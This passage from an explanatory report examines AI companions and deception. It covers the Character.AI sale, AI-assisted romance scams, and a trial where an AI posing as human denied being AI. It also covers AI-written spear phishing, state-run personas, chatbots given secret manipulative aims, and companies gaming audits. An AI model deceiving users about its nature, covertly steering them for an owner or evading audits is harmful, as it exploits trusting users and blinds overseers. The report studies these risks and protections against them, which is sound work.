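If the judge approves the sale, the buyer will get the brand, the website, the mobile apps, the AI models, and the accounts and chat histories of adult users. The sale also includes 58 contracts for servers and other infrastructure, according to The News International. *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the November version of the deal also included the accounts the company uses to sell advertising space.

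The company says it will not transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any associated data, to the buyer. This would remove the 2.1 million accounts that caused the most alarm and leave about 19 million American ones. But the exclusion depends on the company knowing who is under 18. A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth and got past the company's age checks would count as an adult.

Excluding the accounts also doesn't remove what the models have learned from them. Character.AI's documentation says it trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal information from its training text, which people can sometimes recover. The states have asked the judge to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well as the data itself. Excluding those models would seriously hurt the sale, because the models generate the characters' dialogue.

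### Selling the records together with the relationship

Character.AI objects to how the press has described the deal, and says in its announcement that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". The company says that Smirks and Pangs wants to keep the platform running, and that the data will move so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also says the buyer is committed to its standards of safety and privacy.

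The company has a point, because someone who has talked to the same character for two years would probably rather see the app sold than lose both the character and the history. A buyer that runs the app also has a reason to keep its users happy, which a data broker would not have. Nobody has shown that Smirks and Pangs or Octave plans to manipulate anyone.

Someone who wanted to influence users would find the whole platform more useful than the data alone. A data broker who bought the chats would know that a woman is lonely and quarrels with her sister, but would have to approach her as a stranger. A new owner of the app would have the same records and could also decide what her favourite character says to her. The character would seem unchanged to her, with the same name, manner and references to past conversations, even though a different company now wrote its system prompt.

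The people who run the platform may change too. Harrison Dupré notes that Disney has said it will hire most of Character.AI's staff as part of its deal. The new owner may therefore have to run the app without many of the people who know how its safeguards work and who might have objected to attempts to misuse it.

The full $32 million comes to only about $1.50 for each of the 21 million American accounts, and it also pays for the brand, the apps and the models. But the platform is expensive to run. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. At that rate the new owner would lose as much as it had paid within about four months, so it will soon need to cut costs or earn more from each user. It could raise subscription prices, show more advertisements or let advertisers pay for what the characters recommend, which would be more profitable and less visible.

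## False friends run by scammers and governments

Users of Character.AI know they are talking to software, even if they don't know who owns it. Victims of a romance scam think they have met a person, and whoever runs the account means to deceive them from the first message. Outsiders can only guess whether a companion app's owner wants to manipulate anyone, but a scammer's motive is clear. It is unclear how much AI helps scammers.

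### AI in romance scams

In what researchers call romance-baiting, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks or months, then talk them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from these operations in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level workers, many of them survivors of human trafficking whose bosses had forced them to write to strangers all day.

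In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on making contact and building trust, while senior staff handled the request for money. The researchers also asked about AI from late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly to translate, improve their wording and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle was that forced labour was cheaper than an AI model. AI prices have been falling quickly, so this obstacle may not last.

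AI companies have since found scams that are more automated. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group, very likely in Cambodia, that advertised a fake dating agency to men in Indonesia. An AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist greeted the men, and human workers using ChatGPT later pressed them for payments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps. People who download these apps are looking for company, much like users of companion apps, and may not be able to tell the two kinds of app apart.

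### A week of texting with an AI and a person

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether AI could take over the trust-building stage. They told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university employee with six hours' training. The other was an AI system using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o that posed as a person. Both followed plans based on scammers' playbooks but sought only friendship. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

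Participants reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human partner and felt more connected to it. They also rated the AI as somewhat more reliable, though that difference could be due to chance. They sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four).

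The paper describes this gap as significant, but that result is fragile. Everyone had both partners, so the informative cases are the people who installed only one of the two apps. On these numbers, the gap would be significant in a standard two-sided test only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app that it had already mentioned two days earlier, while the human recommended a puzzle app, and some people may have found the productivity app more useful.

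The trial does show that an AI can earn enough trust in a week for many people to do it a small favour, but not that the additional trust caused the additional installations. To establish that, one would need to know whether the people who trusted a partner most were the ones who installed its app, which the paper doesn't report. Participants also had a good reason to comply that was unrelated to friendship, because both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, and an app that a university researcher recommends is probably safe.

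The researchers could not ethically ask for money, which people guard much more carefully than space on their phones. They also told participants to keep talking, so the trial did not measure how many strangers would have answered an AI's first message. On the other hand, the human partners had far less practice than real scammers, and a real scam can continue for months.

Some participants suspected that the AI wasn't human, and a few asked. Nearly all accepted its denials and excuses. But when the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 identified it correctly, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attributed this to hindsight. Participants may also have noticed the differences earlier but had no reason to act on them. They had a real person to compare the AI with, which most scam victims would not have.

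### Phishing emails written for one person

A phishing email poses as a legitimate message to get someone to click a link or reveal a password. Researchers can send harmless versions and count the clicks, so phishing is a good way to test how much personal data helps in deceiving people.

Early language models were not especially good at phishing. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails on 112 people. Between 30 and 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 19 to 28% for generic emails and 69 to 79% for emails that people designed using expert rules.

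*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with 101 people, by which time AI had caught up with human experts. In one group, an AI system looked each person up online and emailed them without human help, and 54% clicked. Emails by human experts also reached 54%, while ordinary spam reached 12%. The AI's emails drew on people's recent projects and collaborators, whereas the experts used only general facts about the group, such as where people studied. The extra detail brought no visible advantage, but the trial changed the writer and the amount of detail together, and each group had only about 25 people.

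*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial, separates these influences better. The researchers emailed about 7,700 staff of a German university as part of its security training. Small AI models running on the researchers' own hardware searched the web for each address, wrote a profile and composed an email to match. About 10.0% of people clicked on these emails, compared with 3.7% for a generic email written by AI and 4.1% for one written by a person.

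The paper concludes that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this overstates its effect. Only people with information about themselves online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without such information, who clicked less often. Among people with public information, 6.0% clicked on the AI's generic email and 4.7% on the human-written one, so personalisation roughly doubled the click rate for comparable people. This comparison is also imperfect because the generic emails were about a survey and a password, while the personalised ones were about topics such as conferences and collaborations.

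How the writer used the information mattered more than having it. A phishing researcher wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same information as the AI and spending seven minutes on each, and 24.2% clicked. The AI's click rate was lower when it had more information, at 12.7% among people with the shortest profiles and 6.3% among those with the longest. With a long profile, the model tended to paraphrase and go off topic, so its emails contained fewer concrete details. People with long profiles may also be more careful, but they were only slightly less likely to click on the generic emails.

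In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues had GPT-4o write phishing emails to 180 American workers, varying only the amount of personal information, from just the name of their workplace to their duties, a colleague and a shared project. Participants knew the emails were fake. Each of the three steps up in detail made an email 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%, which roughly doubled the odds over all three steps. Details that were wrong, vague or out of place made people suspicious. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested 35 AI-written emails based on social media and also found that people tended to be less suspicious of the more personal ones.

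Better writing seems to explain little of the current gain. In the German trial, the AI's generic email did no better than the human one. According to Czybik and colleagues, *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), which covered about 9,000 employees of an American university, had a similar result. In a pilot study of text messages, *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), both GPT-4 and students tailored messages to each participant. Participants said they would click on 28% of GPT-4's messages and 21% of the students', a difference that could be due to chance.

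AI's main effect is to lower the cost of phishing. In the German trial, the AI's personalised emails cost about three cents each and 330 people clicked on them, while 24 people clicked on the emails a researcher spent nearly 12 hours writing. An attacker who needs only one employee's password would choose the AI.

Personal data help much more here than in the political experiments, where they added less than half a point out of 100. In an argument about taxes, a profile is useful only if it leads to a better argument. In an email, a correct personal detail is evidence that the sender is genuine, because people don't expect a stranger to know it. Clicking a link also takes only a second and doesn't require anyone to give up an opinion. Personal data may therefore help someone impersonating a friend more than someone trying to win a debate.

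### Personas and profiles built for governments

The best-known evidence of state-linked work on AI personas concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company that an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. *The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents leaked papers about how the company collects data, profiles individuals and spreads propaganda with AI. In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), they say its system mines social media for people's beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and tailors content to them. The Record describes AI personas meant to win people's trust. GoLaxy denied having a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and said it was not under any government's authority.

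The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy collected and hoped to do than of what it achieved. A company that wants government contracts has a reason to exaggerate its abilities. According to Defense One (2025), GoLaxy had profiles of 117 American lawmakers and more than 2,000 other people, though nobody has publicly confirmed that the Chinese government controls the company directly.

There is some evidence that GoLaxy used its system. Goldstein and Benson say the company ran campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports that Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, analyzed all 399 pages of the leaked documents. The group found that the system was designed to watch Taiwanese politicians, track public opinion during elections and run campaigns to divide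 Taiwanese society. Firstpost noted that nobody had yet observed a campaign against Americans.

GoLaxy is part of a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) argues that private firms are now integral to how the Chinese Communist Party censors, watches and persuades people. The Chinese authorities also run their own operations. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT had refused the user's request for help planning a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but the user had also used it to edit status reports on "cyber special operations". The reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT, and that the wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

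| Operation | What the operators built | What they used | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy | Profiles and AI personas, according to leaked documents | Campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to researchers | No known measurement of changed opinions |
| Chinese "cyber special operations" | Thousands of fake accounts, supported by locally run AI models | Campaigns against critics in China and abroad | OpenAI found online activity that matched some of the reports, which doesn't show that it persuaded anyone |
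| Fake dating agency in Cambodia | An AI receptionist and fake dating sites | Conversations with perhaps hundreds of targets at a time | The scammers' own records suggest thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI couldn't verify |

Only the dating scam has even a rough estimate of its results. Scammers can count the money they take, but a government can't easily tell whether its personas changed anyone's vote.

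Most of the personas in these reports also seem to post in public instead of befriending people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a company that sold influence campaigns and had Claude decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share real users' posts. In public campaigns, the quality of the writing doesn't seem to determine how many people see a post. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the accounts that posted them were much more popular.

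### Disinformation in a private chat

Lies in a private chat are harder to correct than lies in public. Suppose a group wants to defeat the tram line that Dana is about to vote on. If it puts up posters claiming that the tram will double rents, a journalist can photograph one, ask the council and publish a correction the same day. False friends in private chats could instead warn Dana about rents, her neighbour about crime and a shopkeeper about years of roadworks. The stories could contradict each other, because nobody would see them side by side. A journalist who corrected one story would not reach the people who had heard the others.

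A false friend can also answer doubts as soon as they arise. A romance-scam victim told Gressel and colleagues about refusing to invest for a long time while the scammer kept offering reassurance and praising the victim's caution. A written message can't answer a reader's objections, which may be partly why conversations with an AI changed opinions more than written messages did in the 2025 British experiments.

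Software that checks messages for harmful content is poorly suited to detecting this kind of deception. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 250 invented conversations from the early stages of a romance scam. The tools flagged some of them, but always for the wrong reason, such as labelling friendly teasing as harassment. One of the tools caught 97.6% of conversations from a tax scam, which relied on threats and urgency. The romance scams had no such obvious signs, because the messages look like ordinary friendship until somebody asks for money.

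The owner of a companion app already has an audience, but a false friend must first persuade each person to reply and keep replying. OpenAI thinks targeted advertisements were a key reason people responded to the fake dating agency. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they dropped people who replied rarely or kept expressing doubts, because building trust took so much work. AI makes that work easier without making people more willing to answer strangers.

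Each new target is also another person who might report the operation. If one target in 1,000 reports it, approaching 100 people carries about a 10% chance of at least one report, while approaching 10,000 would lead to ten reports on average. Technology companies share such leads. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation of another Cambodian group that was prompted by a lead from WhatsApp. Operators who use a commercial chatbot also risk revealing their plans to the company that runs it, as the user with the status reports did. They can avoid this by running a model on their own computers, as the researchers in the German phishing trial did.

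Competing sources of information are a bigger problem for propagandists than for scammers. A voter hears from the other side, from the news and from family members, often right up to election day, and the effect of one conversation fades over the following months. The victim of an investment scam may hear about the investment only from the scammer, who needs the victim to make only one bad decision.

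Private deception suits fraud better than mass persuasion, partly because of scale. A scammer can live off a few victims, but changing the result of an election can take many thousands of votes. If one in 1,000 people approached reported it, an operation that changed 100,000 votes could expect about 100 reports, even if every approach succeeded.

But a government may care more about a few well-placed people. OpenAI found accounts, probably from China, that drafted emails to American state officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting company. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation that invented personas, some of them Chinese immigrants, to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. If the influencer believes these admirers exist, the operation needs to deceive only one person, who then passes the message on to a real audience.

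## Which protections work and what the law requires

The most common legal safeguard is to tell users of AI companions that they are talking to an AI. This does little to protect them, because nearly all of them already know. In trials, people resisted persuasion better when they learned what a chatbot might be meant to do.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. A third saw no label. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner during it. The rest saw the same label and the chatbot's real instructions, which named the position it would argue for and told it to hide its aim.

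Opinions moved 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 points with one, and 6.3 points when people had also read the instructions. People noticed the label, and 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them no new information because nearly everyone in all three groups knew they had talked to an AI. Of those who saw no label, 30% remembered seeing one anyway.

Reminders may also hurt the people who depend most on a companion. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises an opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that isolated people could feel lonelier when an app tells them that their one source of support isn't human. People often confide in chatbots because they expect software not to judge or tease them, so a reminder might encourage them to disclose more. The researchers call for studies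 of when reminders help. This harm is plausible, but nobody has measured it well yet.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) raises a different doubt about regularly reminding users that a chatbot isn't human. If most people don't see chatbots as very good companions, the reminders may do little good. They could still help someone who is confused, such as a lonely user of an app whose characters claim to be human.

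### Warnings about what the chatbot may want

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a short warning with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may then present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to a model that argued about housing policy or another political question. On average, the warning reduced the change in their opinions by 48% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5%). Also telling some participants which side the model would take made no clear difference.

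The figure of one-half depends partly on the method of calculation. Without the warning, the average change was 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced it by about 2.1 points, which suggests a reduction of only a quarter. The two methods probably weight the experiments differently, and the 8.4 is very uncertain. Some of the 8.4 points may also not have been persuasion. The model usually argued against people's first answers, so, as in the Hong Kong trial of moral judgements, part of the change may be answers drifting back towards the middle. A warning can't reduce that drift, so it may have blocked a larger share of the real persuasion than either figure suggests.

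This warning probably worked better than the AI label because it made people think about motives. A school or newspaper could also give it without the owner's cooperation. But participants read it just before talking to an unfamiliar chatbot. Someone who talks to the same companion every night for months after reading the warning may forget it or decide that it applies only to other chatbots.

People also resist a chatbot more when they think it favours the other side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with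 a politician from that party. Their beliefs changed 28% less than those of people who had read nothing beforehand. They also wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention.

The protective message also made people hold on to beliefs that experts consider mistaken, because the researchers had told ChatGPT to stay truthful. The share who gave up their belief completely fell from 34% to 22%. A politician could use the same message to keep supporters away from accurate information, whether or not the chatbot was biased.

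Ideally, a warning would help people tell good advice from bad. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that notices about the risks of using AI for health information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, but didn't make people more confident about when to rely on it. Only those who had done well on a test of AI knowledge became more confident in their decisions. People's ratings of their own knowledge are a poor substitute for such a test. In the flood-barrier trial, Yazan and colleagues found that people who rated their AI literacy more highly relied on the assistant more.

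The largest effect comes from an interface that points out manipulation during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested this in a trial with 488 people, using a chatbot with a secret harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about money towards risky choices. After the chatbot's third reply, half the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative and labels under the replies that used a manipulative tactic. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and showed the aim it might serve. People with this interface moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than people without it.

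But the labels came from the chatbot, which the researchers had told to choose a tactic and an aim before writing each reply. A real manipulator would not disclose these choices. When two of the researchers judged 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately on which were manipulative, and an AI classifier agreed with them only slightly more often than chance. A companion that casually recommends one lender would be even harder to detect, because its wording could be ordinary.

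### Limiting what the system knows

Other protections are meant to keep private information away from the controller. If a companion doesn't store past conversations, a buyer or an intruder has less to exploit. The companion may still be about as persuasive, since profiles have added little to persuasion in trials. Limits on memory therefore probably do more to prevent surveillance than persuasion.

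The same applies to connected accounts. Martin, who wanted a free weekend in March, might have needed to connect only his calendar. Then his assistant would not have had access to the emails about his electricity bill or his mother. Such limits fail when people find it easier to connect everything, or when the chatbot has already copied details into its memory.

Running the model on the user's device can stop the company from reading chats, provided the app doesn't send copies elsewhere. It doesn't stop the company from steering the user, because the company still trains the model and usually writes the system prompt. Encryption that prevents the operator from reading chats has the same limitation. A freely available model that users download and set up themselves offers more protection, since nobody can change it afterwards without the user knowing. Any slant from its training would remain,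 however, and few people looking for a companion will want to set one up themselves.

Separating chats from advertising removes one reason to exploit the chats. Meta and OpenAI have both promised some separation, which outsiders can't easily check. Separation also wouldn't stop an owner who has political aims and sells no advertising. No published trial appears to have tested whether any of these limits makes people harder to influence.

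### What audits can find

Outsiders can look for covert persuasion because it has to appear in a chatbot's replies. Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits that send a chatbot the same prompts repeatedly and check whether its answers become more political. They expect a general slant to the left or right to be easier to find than a slant on one issue, because it would change answers on many subjects.

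In their experiment, the assistant with the hidden instruction brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor who held 100 similar conversations would have about a 97% chance of seeing this at least once. One mention would be weak evidence of a hidden instruction, since an ordinary assistant might also mention the policy, so the auditor would have to compare the rate with earlier months or other chatbots.

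If the owner applies the hidden instruction to only one account in 1,000, an auditor with 100 test accounts has less than a 10% chance of having any affected account. The chance would be lower if the owner chose people by what they had confided, because a new account with no debts, illnesses or quarrels in its history would never be chosen.

Auditors can partly solve this by creating pairs of accounts with months of invented conversations that differ in one detail. For example, both users might be recently divorced, but only one would have debts. If the companion recommends a lender to one and a free advice service to the other, the auditor has a reason to investigate. Auditors could also ask real users to donate their chats, but those users would have to share intimate information with another party.

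Long histories also matter because harm can develop over many exchanges. On this basis, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), which audits how companions respond to vulnerable users, examines what users disclose together with how the chatbot responds, both in single replies and over time. A test of 500 unconnected questions would miss a companion that slowly discourages someone from seeing a doctor.

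Companies can also cheat on audits. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and an app could similarly give safe answers to well-known audit questions. Publishing system prompts only partly solves this, as Grok's showed, and reveals nothing about training. An auditor with access to the company's records could check what the model actually received and who changed it.

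### What the laboratories promise

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have rules against manipulation, but they differ on whether to track persuasion as a severe risk. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars them from steering users in pursuit of their own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or stressing only one side. The 2025 versions allow general political persuasion, but not content that exploits the weaknesses of particular people or groups.

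Until April 2025, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons in its Preparedness Framework, its plan for severe risks. When it removed persuasion from the tracked categories, it said it would address the problem through its Model Spec, usage policies and investigations of misuse.

Anthropic published a constitution for its model Claude in January 2026. It tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and to treat any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing to the person as a warning sign. Businesses that build products on Claude may give it a persona and limit the topics it discusses, but may not turn it against the basic interests of the people it talks to. Anthropic did not make persuasion a tracked risk in the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying that researchers did not yet understand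 it well enough.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets levels of capability that call for extra safeguards. Its manipulation level describes a model that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. A companion that quietly sends a few thousand people to an expensive lender would probably fall well below that level.

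These rules also restrain models, customers and users more than they restrain the labs. A lab's owner who wanted to steer people could rewrite the rules or train a separate model to do it. Many companion apps have no such rules, and some run on freely available models. A system prompt can override those models' safeguards, as it did in the chatbots that collected personal information.

### How far the law reaches

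Knox and colleagues argue that the harms particular to AI companions are hard to address under existing law. For example, none of the main laws in the United States or the European Union clearly forbids an owner from using a companion to covertly steer adults' political views.

| Law | Who is covered | Would it reach covert political steering by the owner? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots available in California | No |
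| California's SB 1119, mostly from July 2027 | Companion chatbots that people under 18 in California can use | Only the use of children's private data for it |
| New York's companion law | AI companions available in New York | No |
| EU AI Act | AI systems that companies offer or use in the EU | Only if it is manipulative or deceptive and likely to cause significant harm |
| EU data protection law | Companies that handle the data of people in the EU | Only if it misuses personal data |
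| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Humanlike chatbots for the public in China | Possibly, if a private owner did it |
| US consumer protection law | Most businesses | Probably not, unless the company had promised neutrality |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers any chatbot that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. It probably covers general assistants such as ChatGPT, because people also use them for company.

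The law requires operators to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must also have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier draft also required independent audits with a public summary, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law left them out.

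In September 2026 California passed a much stricter law for children, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that even OpenAI supported it. The official text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), addresses several ways companions build attachment and use private data.

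From July 2027, chatbots must have memory between conversations turned off by default for users under 18, and only a parent can turn it on. A partial exception applies to users aged 16 and 17. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of them, discouraging breaks, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. These restrictions would cover many of the replies that companion apps gave to users who said goodbye.

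The law also bans selling children's personal information from chats or using it to target advertisements. An app may still show a labelled advertisement for running shoes to a teenager who has just said they want some, but it can't use that remark to build a profile.

SB 1119 brings back independent audits, which must begin by 2029 and happen every two years. Until 2032 they don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which probably exempts most makers of dedicated companion apps. The auditors check compliance with the law's rules for children, and the public sees only a high-level summary.

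The timing appears to leave a gap in protection. Under SB 243, when operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. SB 1119 deletes that rule without setting a later end date, so under California's usual timetable it ends on 1 January 2027, six months before most of the new protections start.

Neither law mentions political persuasion. The risk assessments in SB 1119 cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A slanted opinion about a tax fits none of these categories. Its limits on data would stop an owner from using a 15-year-old's confessions to tailor political messages. Adults get the same protection only if an operator chooses to treat all users as children instead of determining their ages.

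New York's law defines AI companions as systems that simulate a human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking about emotions unprompted and keeping up conversations about personal matters, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction that the user isn't communicating with a human. This opening notice is required no more than once a day, but if the interaction continues, it must appear again at least every three hours. These rules apply to adults as well as children. The New York State Senate's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) adds a duty to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services.

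A companion could follow all of New York's rules and spend the three hours between notices praising its owner's favourite candidate.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It can apply even if the company didn't intend the distortion. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

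Suppose Dana's companion lies about the cost of the new tram line, and she votes no because of it. The lie is deceptive and changed her decision, but a regulator would also have to show that it was likely to cause significant harm to her or others, which is difficult when the result is one vote. The man whose companion talks him into a ruinous loan would have a stronger case. If a companion used only accurate arguments but hid who was paying for them, lawyers could disagree about whether the concealment alone made the technique deceptive.

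Article 50 of the Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The label in the British trial followed this approach. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr think the EU's rules on political advertising are a better model because those rules require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they used personal data to choose their audience. But the rules don't govern chatbots, and disclosing a chatbot's purpose would protect people only if regulators could check that the disclosure was true.

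Data protection law limits what companies may do with the things users tell their AI companions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data and can't freely reuse it for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Information about health, sex life and political opinions has extra protection, and companies often need explicit consent to use it. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million, partly because Luka had not identified a valid legal basis for processing users' data.

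The owner of an AI companion would probably break data protection law by searching chats for lonely voters and sending each of them a tailored political message. Giving every user the same slanted answer might not break it, because that requires no personal data. The law is therefore most useful against targeted messages, which outside audits are least able to detect, although a regulator would still need a complaint or a leak to know where to look.

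### China and the Federal Trade Commission

In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact with people emotionally. The draft prohibited providers from manipulating users' emotions or leading them into unreasonable decisions. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, an easy way to leave, and separate consent before a company could train models on intimate conversations.

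Such rules could restrain a private owner who used a companion to promote political views, but they would not protect users from the Chinese government, which already expects AI services to uphold official values. A companion that steered people towards the Communist Party's position would be complying with its policy.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children, earn money from engagement and use personal information. The commission issued the orders for a study, without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

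The Commission could plausibly act against an app that falsely promised confidentiality or presented a paid recommendation as a friend's advice. It would find it much harder to act against an app's owner who used the companion to spread their own political opinions without selling anything or promising neutrality.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers must put their clients' interests before their own, because clients trust them with secrets and can't easily check their advice. The law professor Jack Balkin has argued that companies that collect personal data should have similar obligations. In 2021 Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a general duty of loyalty, which would forbid companies from using people's data or designing products in ways that conflict with the interests of those who trust them.

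This would make a companion's hidden conflict of interest unlawful in itself. Dana would only have to show that her companion had secretly served the tram's opponents while acting as her friend, not that her vote had harmed anyone.

In the United States, a company could challenge regulation by arguing that its chatbot's opinions are the company's own speech, like a newspaper's editorials. The Supreme Court gave this argument some support in 2024, when it treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as a form of expression. But in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold that Character.AI's output was speech. A law requiring political neutrality would be especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. A duty to disclose whose aims the chatbot serves would interfere less with what it may say,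 though companies could still challenge it as compelled speech.

Proof is a more practical problem, because a companion's criticism of the tram doesn't reveal whether anyone told it to criticise. The average effect of covert remarks in the basic income experiment was also so small that no individual could show the remarks had changed their vote. The law could avoid these difficulties by punishing the hidden instruction, whatever its effect, and by making companies keep records of system prompts, memory edits and payments for recommendations. Such records would be less useful against a slant that came from training, because there might be no single document stating the aim.

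The duty is also vague. A companion that tells a man to drink less may serve him better than one that agrees with him, but people will disagree about whether it should encourage him to leave his wife. Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in 2019 that a company can hardly be loyal to users if its profits depend on exploiting their data and its directors answer to shareholders. They feared that a weak duty would make such businesses look more trustworthy than they are.

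Lawmakers can make the duty clearer by listing forbidden conduct, as California has done for children. Companies may then look for tactics the list leaves out. A narrow rule for adults could forbid a companion to promote a product, candidate or cause on behalf of its owner or a paying customer without telling the user. Courts could apply this rule without deciding what is good for anyone, and it would cover both the lender and the tram's opponents.
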